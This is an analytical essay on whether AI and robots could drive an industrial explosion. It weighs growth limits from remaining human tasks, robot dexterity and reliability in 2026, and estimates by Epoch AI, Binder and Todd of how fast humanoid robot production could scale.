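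A long wait for permits would not necessarily slow exponential growth much, because companies could apply years ahead, before committing any steel or machines to the site. A cap on the number of approvals would slow growth far more. If a country approved only 100 new power plants a year, it could add no more than 100 a year however fast robots could build them, and growth would become linear.

Binder argues in AI Frontiers that regulation would delay an industrial explosion but not stop it. If one country banned the machines, another could build them and soon have a much larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles annually, a two-year lead means four times the output. Countries would have a real incentive to build the machines, but Binder's claim that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere is doubtful at first. A permissive country without its own advanced chip industry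 would have to import chips, and the few countries that make them and the equipment to produce them could refuse to sell. A ban by those few might hold for years, though it would become harder to enforce as other countries learned to make the equipment.

### The last few percent of the work

All these growth rates assume that machines do all the work. If people must do 5% of it, as in AI Frontiers' example of one task in 20, today's workforce could support up to 20 times today's output. This limit assumes that everyone moves into the remaining tasks and that each unit of output always needs the same amount of human work. The table shows how the limit depends on the human share.

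| Work that must stay human | Most output the workforce can support | Doublings to get there | Years if output doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times today's | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 20 times | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100 times | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 10.0 | 10.0 |

So the threshold isn't sharp at the start. With 95% of the work automated, there would be plenty of people to do the rest, and the supply of machines would limit growth, much as it would with full automation. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way while output would still fall to zero if everyone stopped work, which means production would not yet have reached adequacy in Cotra's sense.

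The tasks that still need people limit how long growth can continue. Once everyone available is doing them, output can double again only if each unit takes half as much human work. Automating four fifths of the remaining 5% of tasks would allow only 2.3 more doublings.

Binder expects that an economy 20 times as large would probably have automated the last tasks. He offers no direct evidence, but the incentives make his view more plausible. Lee's point that companies would save little by replacing the last workers holds only while workers are plentiful. When the economy nears its limit, a great deal of machinery depends on each hour of human work, so a robot that could save that hour would be worth far more than the worker's present wage, though this doesn't guarantee that anyone can build one.

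The limit could also be much lower than the table suggests. With a 5% human share, output could at most double if only one worker in ten could learn the remaining tasks. If half the workforce stayed in schools, hospitals and government, output could grow tenfold rather than twentyfold.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, includes two extreme assumptions about displaced workers. Either they move smoothly into tasks that AI can't yet do, or they leave the workforce for good. In the 5% example, the first assumption limits output to 20 times today's level. The second allows no growth, because the people already doing the tasks AI can't do can support only today's output.

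GATE is more flexible than this example. AI takes over tasks gradually as computing grows, and users can choose how easily AI and human work substitute for each other. Adjustment costs make it more expensive to expand computing and other capital quickly. Users can also add an input in fixed supply, such as land, which may limit growth even when AI does most of the work.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the model does not distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones, so it can't represent a period in which AI does nearly all office work while people still repair the mines. The model also assumes a planner who chooses investment to benefit consumers, whereas real companies and governments may invest too little, or may try to beat a rival by building far more than consumers would want.

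### Weak links

Economists call tasks that hold back everything else weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model in which every task is essential, and unlimited output from some tasks can't make up for too little of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily tasks can replace one another. When it is below one, the scarcest tasks limit total output.

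Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and tasks accounting for a tenth of costs stay at today's level. Total output can then never rise more than tenfold, and the fixed tasks slow growth long before that limit. If machines do ten times as much of everything else, output rises 5.3-fold. If they do a hundred times as much, it rises 9.2-fold.

Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American history and project growth under two scenarios. If AI continues the broad historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Real income can't be infinite, so the model no longer describes a possible economy at that point.

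The paper is a preliminary draft. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines took over in each year, which they call a "heroic measurement", so the dates deserve little weight. The finding that a few remaining tasks can delay an explosion for decades is more robust, because it follows from the assumption that every task is essential.

Binder's figures are compatible with theirs because he calculates how fast production could grow after full automation, while they ask how long the economy might take to get there. They also measure the growth of the whole economy, including services such as childcare, while he counts only physical production. He argues that people may always want human babysitters, but that this would not stop factories from multiplying. That seems right for babysitting, but it doesn't apply to jobs like repairing the only machine that makes a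 vital part, which are the weak links that matter for an industrial explosion.

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, complained that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, and Binder comes close to saying so himself. In Part 1 of *The AI industrial explosion*, he writes that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. He also assumes that the research needed to create AI and robot workers is already done. An annual doubling time therefore suggests that machines could multiply a thousandfold within one or two decades if full automation arrives, but it gives no reason to expect an explosion by any particular year.

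Forecasters could judge timing better if they knew what share of the work machines can't yet do, but nobody seems to have measured this for the AI production stack. According to *Explosive growth from substitution*, even the share of costs that goes to human labour in today's AI supply chain is very uncertain, and nobody has seriously tried to estimate it. Starting would be fairly easy, since different researchers could study the mines, fabs and power plants separately. A high labour share would show that people still do much of the work, but a low one would not prove that machines could nearly do without them, because a few technicians can be indispensable and still account for very little of the cost.

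## Could AI that does remote work also do physical work?

Fast growth requires machines that can do nearly all the work in mines, factories and building sites, and nobody has built a full set of them. In Part 5 of *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder argues that this gap would close soon after AGI. He thinks an AI that can do essentially all remote work could soon learn to operate robots good enough for industry, and that engineers could design those robots without new science. If he is right, the physical milestones should follow AGI about as quickly as factories can produce the machines. Otherwise, physical work such as repairing power plants could still need people decades after AI can do every office job.

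### Binder's argument

The argument, which AI Frontiers published in a shorter version in August 2026, has four premises:

1. An AI that can do all remote work can also learn to operate machines.
2. An economy that only has to build more machines needs the trades of heavy industry, and hardly any waiters, teachers or doctors.
3. Most of the tasks in those trades need no hands.
4. Existing machines, or machines that engineers could design with known methods, can physically do most of the tasks that remain.

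Binder concludes that a lack of good robot designs would add little delay. Mass production would take several years anyway, and companies could use AGI to improve the designs during that time.

Binder's case that AI could learn to operate machines starts with people who already do physical work remotely, such as surgeons and drone pilots. Remote work as a whole requires real-time control, spatial reasoning, predicting how objects will move, and learning on the job. A person with these abilities can use unfamiliar controls passably within hours and proficiently within months. Hands are harder to control because they need constant small corrections, and the largest AI models respond too slowly to make them. Developers therefore combine a large model, which chooses the next action, with faster software that moves the joints. He expects brute-force practice to work well for the faster software,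 because a grasp takes only a second or two and a fleet of robot arms or a simulator can repeat it vast numbers of times.

The strength of the first premise depends on the definition of AGI. People can control a robot from a desk, so if "all remote work" includes that job, the premise is true by definition, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive must already account for the difficulty of robot control. A forecaster who dates AGI to when AI can do programming, law and accounting still has to show that skill at those jobs carries over to controlling robots. Binder accepts that an AI could in principle do paperwork without being able to operate a crane, but he doesn't expect the technology to develop that way.

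### Which tasks need hands

The automated economy in Binder's input-output calculation is mostly heavy industry. He lists the occupations it needs and breaks them down into activities using O\*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do. He weights each activity by the number of people who perform it.

The database doesn't specify what it would take to automate an activity. Binder made that judgement himself when he sorted the activities into categories.

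| What the task requires | Share of tasks | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or only a remote worker | 53% | AI in a datacenter |
| Operating a vehicle or machine | 6% | Sensors on the machine and AI at the controls |
| Looking, measuring or reading instruments | 8% | Fixed sensors, drones and four-legged robots |
| Movement and dexterity in factories | 16.5% | Robot arms and simple grippers |
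| Movement and dexterity in the field | 10.5% | Construction machines with arms and exchangeable tools |
| Movement and dexterity in maintenance and repair | 6% | Roughly human-shaped robots |

Binder says only that "more than half" of the tasks don't require anyone on site; 53% is the remainder after subtracting his other categories. He estimates that 33% of tasks require movement and dexterity, and divides this manual work into 50% in factories, 32% in the field and 18% in maintenance and repair. The table gives these as shares of all tasks.

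The remote tasks are mostly data collection, paperwork and coordination, which rarely require an advanced degree, so AI much less capable than a top scientist might be able to do them.

But these are shares of tasks, not of working hours. Binder's weighting counts an activity that 10,000 people do all day the same as one that 10,000 people do for ten minutes. Many jobs also combine categories in ways that are hard to separate. An electrician may read a meter, report a fault and replace a fuse in one visit, which covers three categories. Automating the meter reading and the report saves little labor if someone still has to drive out to replace the fuse. The breakdown is therefore more useful for deciding which machines to build than for estimating how many fewer workers an employer would need.

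### The physical work that remains

Factories are the easiest place to automate manual work because their designers control the surroundings. Robot arms are already stronger and more precise than human arms, but engineers have to program every motion, and fitting an arm into a production line costs several times as much as the arm. AI that detected a misplaced part and adjusted to it would remove much of that cost. Other machines already do the skilled part of some tasks. An automatic screwdriver, for example, can detect a crossed thread from the resistance. A person usually still feeds in the parts, but this takes fairly little precision.

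Binder's main exception in factories is the wire harness, the bundle of cables that runs through a car or a large machine. Machines can cut, strip and tape the wires, but none can lay out a whole harness, because cables flop about and almost every variant is different.

Binder thinks the manual work that remains on building sites is coarse and heavy, such as joining buried pipes, tying reinforcing bars, and catching and bolting steel beams lowered by crane. He imagines small demolition robots with exchangeable tools, and lifts that carry robot arms up a building instead of workers. This is the least developed part of his case. He says a rigorous assessment would grade each task by difficulty and look for other ways to do the hard ones, but that he has not attempted one.

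Installation, maintenance and repair make up only 6% of the tasks but include the most difficult ones, because every breakdown is different and the faulty part may be in a cramped space. Binder points out that diagnosing the fault is cognitive work, so the robot's body only has to reach the part and fix it. He is least sure that robots can handle stiff cables, push hard without a support, or work by feel on something out of sight, such as a connector behind a flange. A robot could clamp itself to the equipment to push harder, but he has no similar solution for working by feel.

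His alternative is to avoid such repairs. Technicians at datacenters and in aviation often replace a whole module and repair the old one on a bench. New plants could make these swaps easier, with cable runs that machines can reach and pins that guide each module into place. This doesn't help much at old power plants and refineries, where he expects some of the work to stay manual for a while.

Binder guesses that if people tried to automate everything today, they would fail to automate a few percent of tasks. People could do those tasks while an industrial explosion got under way, but AI would not yet be self-sufficient.

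### Robots at work in 2026

The robots that do the most paid work are still those that mainly move around. Binder notes that Waymo's driverless taxis operate in more than ten American cities and that Amazon has over a million mobile robots in its warehouses. Most published results for robots that use hands come from the developers' own measurements.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which controls several kinds of robot, is a good example because the company published results for individual tasks. The figures below come from Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, except the one for precise insertion, which comes from eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*.

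| Task | Type of hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a part precisely | Two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
| Picking up and placing objects | Two-fingered gripper | 74.2% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five-fingered hand | 92% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Five-fingered hand | 44% |
| Ziplock bag task | Five-fingered hand | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Five-fingered hand | 36% |
| Dustpan task | Five-fingered hand | 32% |

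In November 2026 DeepMind announced a successor, which Parada (2026) describes in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movement. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), DeepMind tested it on more than 200 laboratory tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the task. An increase of that size would raise a 40% success rate to between 52% and 80%.

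The company also tried the model on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and arranged them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, succeeding 96% of the time. In UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, DeepMind's Kanishka Rao says closing the 4% gap will be difficult. Carolina Parada, who leads the company's robotics work, adds that developers have to trade accuracy on particular tasks against the range of tasks a robot can do.

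Robots do worse in places they have never seen. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, tested them on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

Some factory trials have lasted much longer than a demonstration. The Chinese company AGIBOT streamed its G2 robots working in a real factory for six days and claimed a success rate close to 100% (Wojciechowska, *Roboty humanoidalne zmieniają przemysł. AGIBOT G2 udowadnia skuteczność w prawdziwej fabryce!*, 2026). A live stream is harder to fake than an edited video, though the company presumably picked a task that its robots do well.

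At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, Figure's robots worked for over 1,250 hours across eleven months and loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts, about one every 50 seconds. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that the robots did only this one operation, in an area prepared for it, while people nearby handled anything unexpected. It also notes that nobody has publicly shown that a humanoid on a production line pays for itself.

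The closest case to ordinary employment is a Chinese workshop that makes wheel bearings, where about a dozen Kuavo humanoids load and unload parts. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that in a year they ran for around 1,000 hours and completed over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. Each loading takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15. If every part needed one loading, a single worker could have done the same job in 250 hours, or a little over six weeks. A 2% failure rate would mean a failed part roughly every 50 minutes of running time. The robots are doing real production work, but on these figures they don't yet look like a cheap substitute for people.

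### The sense of touch

Grippers do better than five-fingered hands in DeepMind's results, and one explanation is that robots lack a good sense of touch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that current training methods can't make up for this. The gripping skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 at each fingertip. They detect pressure, stretching and the faint vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. The Robot Report gives the same total and notes that people can do many manual tasks blindfolded.

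Brooks describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and needed about four times as long.

Brooks also argues that companies are collecting the wrong data. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because people had already found ways to record and transmit them. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to store and replay touch. Figure and Tesla train robots on videos of people at work, but the videos don't record the forces involved. Other developers have an operator guide the robot through a task hundreds of times, but the operator usually can't feel what the robot touches or control its fingers finely. He thinks profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are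 more than ten years away.

Results since then support him in part. He cited his colleague Benjie Holson's list of challenges that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Binder reports that within months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since set harder tasks that no robot has done. Figure's robots completed 56% of the household trials with its data on human behaviour and only 9% without it, so such data clearly helps, but folding towels and making beds require little sensitivity or force.

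The light bulb results fit Brooks's account better. The same hand succeeded in 92% of attempts to remove a bulb but 36% of attempts to screw one in. Screwing in a bulb requires keeping it aligned while turning it, as eesel AI explains. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* reports that the hand's maker claims more than 1,000 touch sensors per fingertip, about as many receptors as a human fingertip has. Either DeepMind's software had not learned to use those sensors well, or it didn't use them, in which case the result shows only that vision was not enough.

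Binder replies that most industrial work doesn't require a human hand. People with numb fingertips can still pick up a full glass without spilling it, and amputees farm and weld with a hook made of two rigid fingers. A slow robot might also be worth buying. AI Frontiers calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and matches a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. At a quarter of the speed it would take 24 weeks, not counting repairs and electricity.

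These comparisons are weaker than they look, because a person with numb fingertips or a hook can still feel forces in their arm muscles and has a human brain to compensate. A better answer is to change the task, for example by mounting the tool on the arm. Brooks himself describes how warehouses adopted suction cups and how soft packaging then changed to suit them.

Brooks is criticizing the idea of a humanoid that can step into any manual job, and Binder's argument depends on such robots only at old sites. Someone could accept everything Brooks says about touch and still expect grippers and mounted tools to run newly built factories. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

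### Durability and rare failures

Lee's objections would apply even to a robot with excellent hands. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. In the interview with Cotra and Lee, he gives the example of Starship, which makes small pavement delivery robots. When he visited one of its sites six years earlier, the robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. They needed no major hardware breakthrough, and the company has grown a great deal since, but they are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs and thin profit margins slowed their spread. Low margins are less of an obstacle in chip production, where extra output is worth far more than a lunch delivery.

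He also warns that it is hardest to predict how long the last failures will take to eliminate. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, but nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Factory robots have the same problem. A robot that handles 72 parts an hour, the pace at BMW, would fail about every 21 minutes at 96% reliability and about every 14 hours at 99.9%. At the higher reliability, one technician could look after many robots instead of very few.

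Binder answers that a process that works 99.9% of the time is good enough if AI can recognise and fix the exceptions. He blames Waymo's slow expansion on its software, which isn't generally intelligent and so requires the company to map and prepare for each new city. This reply is fair if AGI handles surprises as well on a factory floor as in an office, but that is part of what Binder has to show.

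On durability, he points out that nobody has had much reason to build a tough general-purpose body while the software was too weak to use it. Humanoid makers design for homes, where safety matters more than strength. Industrial arms can lift up to 2,300 kilograms, and sealed versions survive in foundries. But these arms don't have to carry batteries or move small fingers. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

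Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, for example with bigger knobs. He and Binder therefore agree that redesign could make up for clumsy hands, and they now disagree mainly about how soon robots will be cheap and reliable.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee doubted that AI could easily learn the unwritten knowledge of chip-factory workers, and Cotra thought it could. Binder adds that office workers also rely on knowledge that no manual explains, so an AI that can do all remote jobs must already be good at picking it up. Once one copy of the AI has learned something, every other copy can have it.

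Lee also questions the incentive to automate fabs further. If machines already do most of the routine work, replacing the remaining staff might save some salaries without producing many more chips. Cotra and the interviewer, Collier, answer that the gain would come from building more fabs. Chipmakers trying to expand in the United States can't find enough people with the right training, and AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply.

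The incentive to train AI on this work therefore seems strong, but learning could still be slow. A wafer takes weeks or months to pass through a fab, so it may take that long to learn whether a new setting caused a fault. Running a thousand copies of the AI doesn't help if they all have to experiment on the same machine. Even a simple task can take a lot of practice. City News Service reports that the robots in the wheel-bearing workshop could not hold the parts steadily at first and needed about 15,000 training attempts. Oil on the floor, changing light and people walking past then caused problems that laboratory training had not covered.

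AI would learn much faster if it could watch experienced staff at work before they left. It would have far more difficulty in Lee's thought experiment, where everyone in the industry disappears at once.

### Brains or bodies

Cotra and Binder think that robots mainly lack good software. Cotra compares them to self-driving cars, which already had adequate hardware but needed better software. Lee thinks robots' hardware is inadequate too. Brooks objects that robots need both better touch sensors and a way to learn from them.

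Teleoperation helps separate the two explanations because a person controls the robot's body. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery remotely. More recently, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset used 1X's humanoid NEO to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle and fold laundry. NEO's body is evidently good enough for these chores, even if AI can't yet use it to do them reliably. But the robot was slow and did nothing that required much force, and nobody can tell from a short demonstration how long its motors will last.

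When a teleoperated robot fails, the cause is less clear. The body may be inadequate, or the operator may be unable to feel what the robot is touching. AI could read every sensor in the robot directly, so it might eventually control the same body better than a human operator. But AI can also have connection problems. For example, Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands.

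A trial on real repairs could measure how much each problem matters. Suppose technicians complete 98 of 100 repairs with their own hands and 70 when they operate a robot, and AI completes 40 with the same robot. The AI's control accounts for the gap between 40 and 70, and the robot's body and its connection to the operator account for the gap between 70 and 98. If better feedback to the operator raised the technicians' result with the robot from 70 to 90, most of the second gap would have come from the connection.

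Cotra wants to know whether $100 million could buy a great robot hand. If it could, today's hands are poor mostly because there has been too little demand for better ones, and good robot hardware should follow soon after AI that can control it well. AI is already speeding up work on robot control. For example, DeepMind used its language model Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulations from a real scene and to investigate why robots failed.

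If money is not enough, the timing depends more on sensors, motors and materials. AGI could help design these, but someone would still have to run the new parts for long periods to find out how they wear. That testing could delay robots taking over repairs in old plants by years, even if new factories with simpler tasks needed very few people by then.

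## How fast robots could be manufactured

Once engineers have a robot that can do most manual work, they can copy its software to other robots almost at once, but factories still have to build each robot's legs, motors and gearboxes. The physical milestones would therefore be reached only after factories had made enough robots. How long that takes depends on how fast production can grow and how many robots are needed.

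### Robot output in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a study of how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks. It starts from output in 2025 and the trend over the previous three years.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
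| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the humanoid trend continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Epoch AI has little confidence in this figure, because it is easier to double output from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and few buyers yet want humanoids for useful work. The quadruped trend is more reliable, since companies buy quadrupeds for inspection and security. Chinese makers have also cut prices to as little as $1,600, over 90% below those of the American firm Boston Dynamics.

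Humanoid output has kept growing almost as fast since then. The research firm Counterpoint counted 16,000 new humanoids in 2025, according to Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026). It counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), and over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

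Other counts differ widely. 世界新聞網's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量 研究報告：前5強都中企* (2026) reports both Counterpoint's figure of 22,000 and a Chinese industry group's claim that China alone shipped over 40,000 humanoids in the same six months. The two groups probably define a humanoid or a shipment differently. Comparing one group's 2025 figure with the other's 2026 figure would give a badly wrong growth rate.

Few of these robots are used in manufacturing. According to Counterpoint, about 13% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into manufacturing and 5% into warehousing, together about 4,000 robots. Over 60% went to entertainment, research, education and training-data collection. Counterpoint had predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of new humanoids in 2027. But IT之家 reports that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage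 in late 2026, and that most of the growth came from places like theme parks and shops.

The sales figures are poor evidence of demand for robot labour, but better evidence that companies are learning to make humanoids in large numbers. The largest maker, AgiBot, had built 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

### Past surges in demand

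Demand for robots would jump if they became good enough to replace workers. Epoch AI looked at past cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a complex product. In the table, a growth factor of 2 means output doubled each year, and the last column is the later factor divided by the earlier one.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
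| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Epoch AI takes 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, which exclude the rubber and the drones. It then assumes that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027, when the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months, an annual growth factor of about 2.5. Multiplying that factor by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5 to 5.5. After three years of growth at those rates, output would be between 9 and 34 million a year, which Epoch AI rounds to 10 to 30 million.

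The starting point looks reasonable. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were at an annual rate of 64,000. If output doubled every ten months, which is slower than its recent growth, it would reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

The acceleration is harder to justify. Production of most items in the table was growing slowly before the war, and a slow-growing industry is presumably easier to speed up than one that already more than doubles every year. Only American tank production started with a growth rate similar to that of humanoids. Applying its acceleration of 1.7 to humanoids would give about 17 million a year by the end of 2030.

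Robots that could replace workers might also attract far more money than any of these wartime products did. But wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, while a robot company would have to buy the factories or persuade their owners to switch.

### Factories and gearboxes

Robot makers could not meet a surge in demand until they had enough factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking, and Epoch AI thinks a robot factory in China could take six to nine months to build if cost were not a constraint. Building one in most Western countries would take two years or more. Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

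Epoch AI bases its estimate of the factory space needed to make humanoid robots on RoboFab, a plant owned by the American company Agility. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. Epoch AI assumes it could make 6,000, or about 0.09 per square foot. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, roughly the area of 20 very large car factories.

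The plant currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate relies heavily on a company's target. The estimate is still plausible, because car factories produce about 0.1 vehicles per square foot and a humanoid takes up no more space than a car.

Epoch AI expects that 40,000 people could build these factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and with as many workers per unit of floor space, these factories would need almost 800,000. Larger factories would probably need fewer people per robot. Even 800,000 is a small number of workers for the world's manufacturers to find, and most of the jobs need no advanced skills.

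Components limit production more than workers do. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarcest parts are reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong joint movement. The table shows how many humanoids the world's current output of these parts could supply if all of it went to humanoids. The 12 strain wave gears per robot is inferred from Epoch AI's totals.

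| Type of reducer | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that bear heavy loads, such as thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, common in elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for tight spaces such as wrists | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

A limit of 500,000 humanoids a year is about 30 times the number made in 2025, but only about eight times the production rate of late 2026. The true limit is lower, because industrial robot arms and other machines also need gearboxes. Expanding the supply of planetary gearboxes alone would not raise the limit, because each robot also needs cycloidal ones. Torque sensors and precise position sensors would run short next, at 1.25 million humanoids a year.

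The robot in this calculation has simple hands. Tesla's latest Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Epoch AI says designs like this could triple the number of reducers per robot. If a robot needed three times as many reducers of every type, the limit would fall to about 170,000 robots a year. The number of robots the world could make therefore depends partly on whether industrial robots need human-like hands, which is disputed.

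Reducers are much easier to make than chips because they need micrometre rather than nanometre accuracy and don't require clean rooms. Epoch AI expects output to grow at least fourfold by 2030 based on existing plans. It thinks a surge in demand could plausibly raise output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

### Epoch AI's scenario for 2030

If demand jumped at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding the supply of reducers. Epoch AI therefore gives lower figures for the end of 2030 than the wartime cases suggest. It considers a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck, and probably simple designs without dexterous hands. Quadrupeds are simpler, and Epoch AI's central estimate for them is 8 to 15 million a year.

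The scenario assumes that the robots are already good enough to sell, but buyers may have stricter standards than engineers. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute, so many industrial customers want machines that work 99.99% of the time. Agility has reportedly achieved this in a few specific applications, but not with a general-purpose robot. If robots could do most manual tasks in 2027 but weren't reliable enough until 2030, the surge would be delayed by three years.

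Epoch AI mostly leaves out robots that build more robots and assumes that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. It expects robots to speed up production only after companies have deployed many of them, so the omission matters less in the first few years than later.

By Epoch AI's figures, a shortage of assembly workers would not limit production, so replacing them with robots would save little time. Robots would help more if they could build a factory in three months instead of nine, or make the machines that cut gears. AI managers might help even before there were many robots, for instance by redesigning the robot to use fewer scarce parts. Once robots and other machines could do all the work of making more machines, growth would depend on how long this closed production loop took to double.

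### Binder's and Todd's estimates

In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder supposes that robots and AI can suddenly replace every American worker. He then calculates how quickly a planner could shift the economy towards machinery, metals and construction while people consume as much as they do now. If plants run round the clock and each robot costs $30,000, he estimates there would be over 20 million robots by about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth.

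*The AI industrial explosion part 5* concludes that manufacturing is not the obstacle, because making robots at scale would take only a few years once people knew what to build.

In his model, power plants limit economic growth more than robots do, so a country could have plenty of robots and still wait years for the electricity to run many more factories. Energy production takes 2.4 years to double if new plants start working as soon as someone pays for them. It takes 4.3 years with an average construction delay of six months and half of all output invested, and 6.7 years with a one-year delay and only 30% invested.

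Binder compares his robot numbers with Epoch AI's and finds them broadly similar. A rough calculation supports him. If humanoid output grew steadily from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 7 million a year at the end of 2030, and kept growing at the same rate, the total would pass 20 million about four years after the surge began.

But the two estimates rest on different assumptions, and their agreement may be partly luck. Binder's robot figures include no construction delay, and his model divides the economy into only 71 sectors, so it can't show a shortage of one kind of gearbox. Both omissions make his figures too high for the first few years. Epoch AI's estimate may be too low, because it assumes people do all the work that Binder assigns to machines. Binder also counts robots of any shape, while the 20 million in the rough calculation are all humanoids.

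Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that converted car factories could be making about a billion humanoid robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The world makes 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. If factories could turn half of that capacity by weight over to robots weighing about 80 kilograms each, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds up to a billion.

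He expects enough demand for this because the robots would be cheap. If costs fall by 20% with every doubling of output, a thousandfold increase in output would lower the price from $100,000 to about $10,000. A robot that worked nonstop for three years would then cost about 40 cents an hour, excluding maintenance and electricity.

Weight is a poor guide to what a factory can make, because much of a car's weight is pressed steel, while an 80-kilogram humanoid has dozens of joints. Todd's method, which converts by weight, gives more than nine robots per car. Epoch AI's figures for floor space give about one, so the same car factories would make roughly 80 million humanoids a year. A billion humanoids would also need 6 billion planetary gearboxes, 2,000 times the present supply. Todd says that a part such as a particular sensor could become the bottleneck, and he asks people who know about manufacturing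 how feasible the conversion would be.

Todd's five-year timeline would also require faster growth than any case in Epoch AI's table. Production would have to grow tenfold every year to get from his starting point of 10,000 robots a year to a billion. American synthetic rubber, the fastest case, grew less than fivefold a year. Todd calculates that without the car factories, reaching a billion would take 17 years of doubling every year.

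Binder's model gives another reason to doubt that conversion would help so much. Letting the model's planner scrap or repurpose existing buildings and equipment speeds up the growth of energy production by a few months at most. Most useful equipment is already used to make things that people want, and much of the rest of the country's capital is housing. Todd avoids this problem only by assuming that the world goes without new cars.

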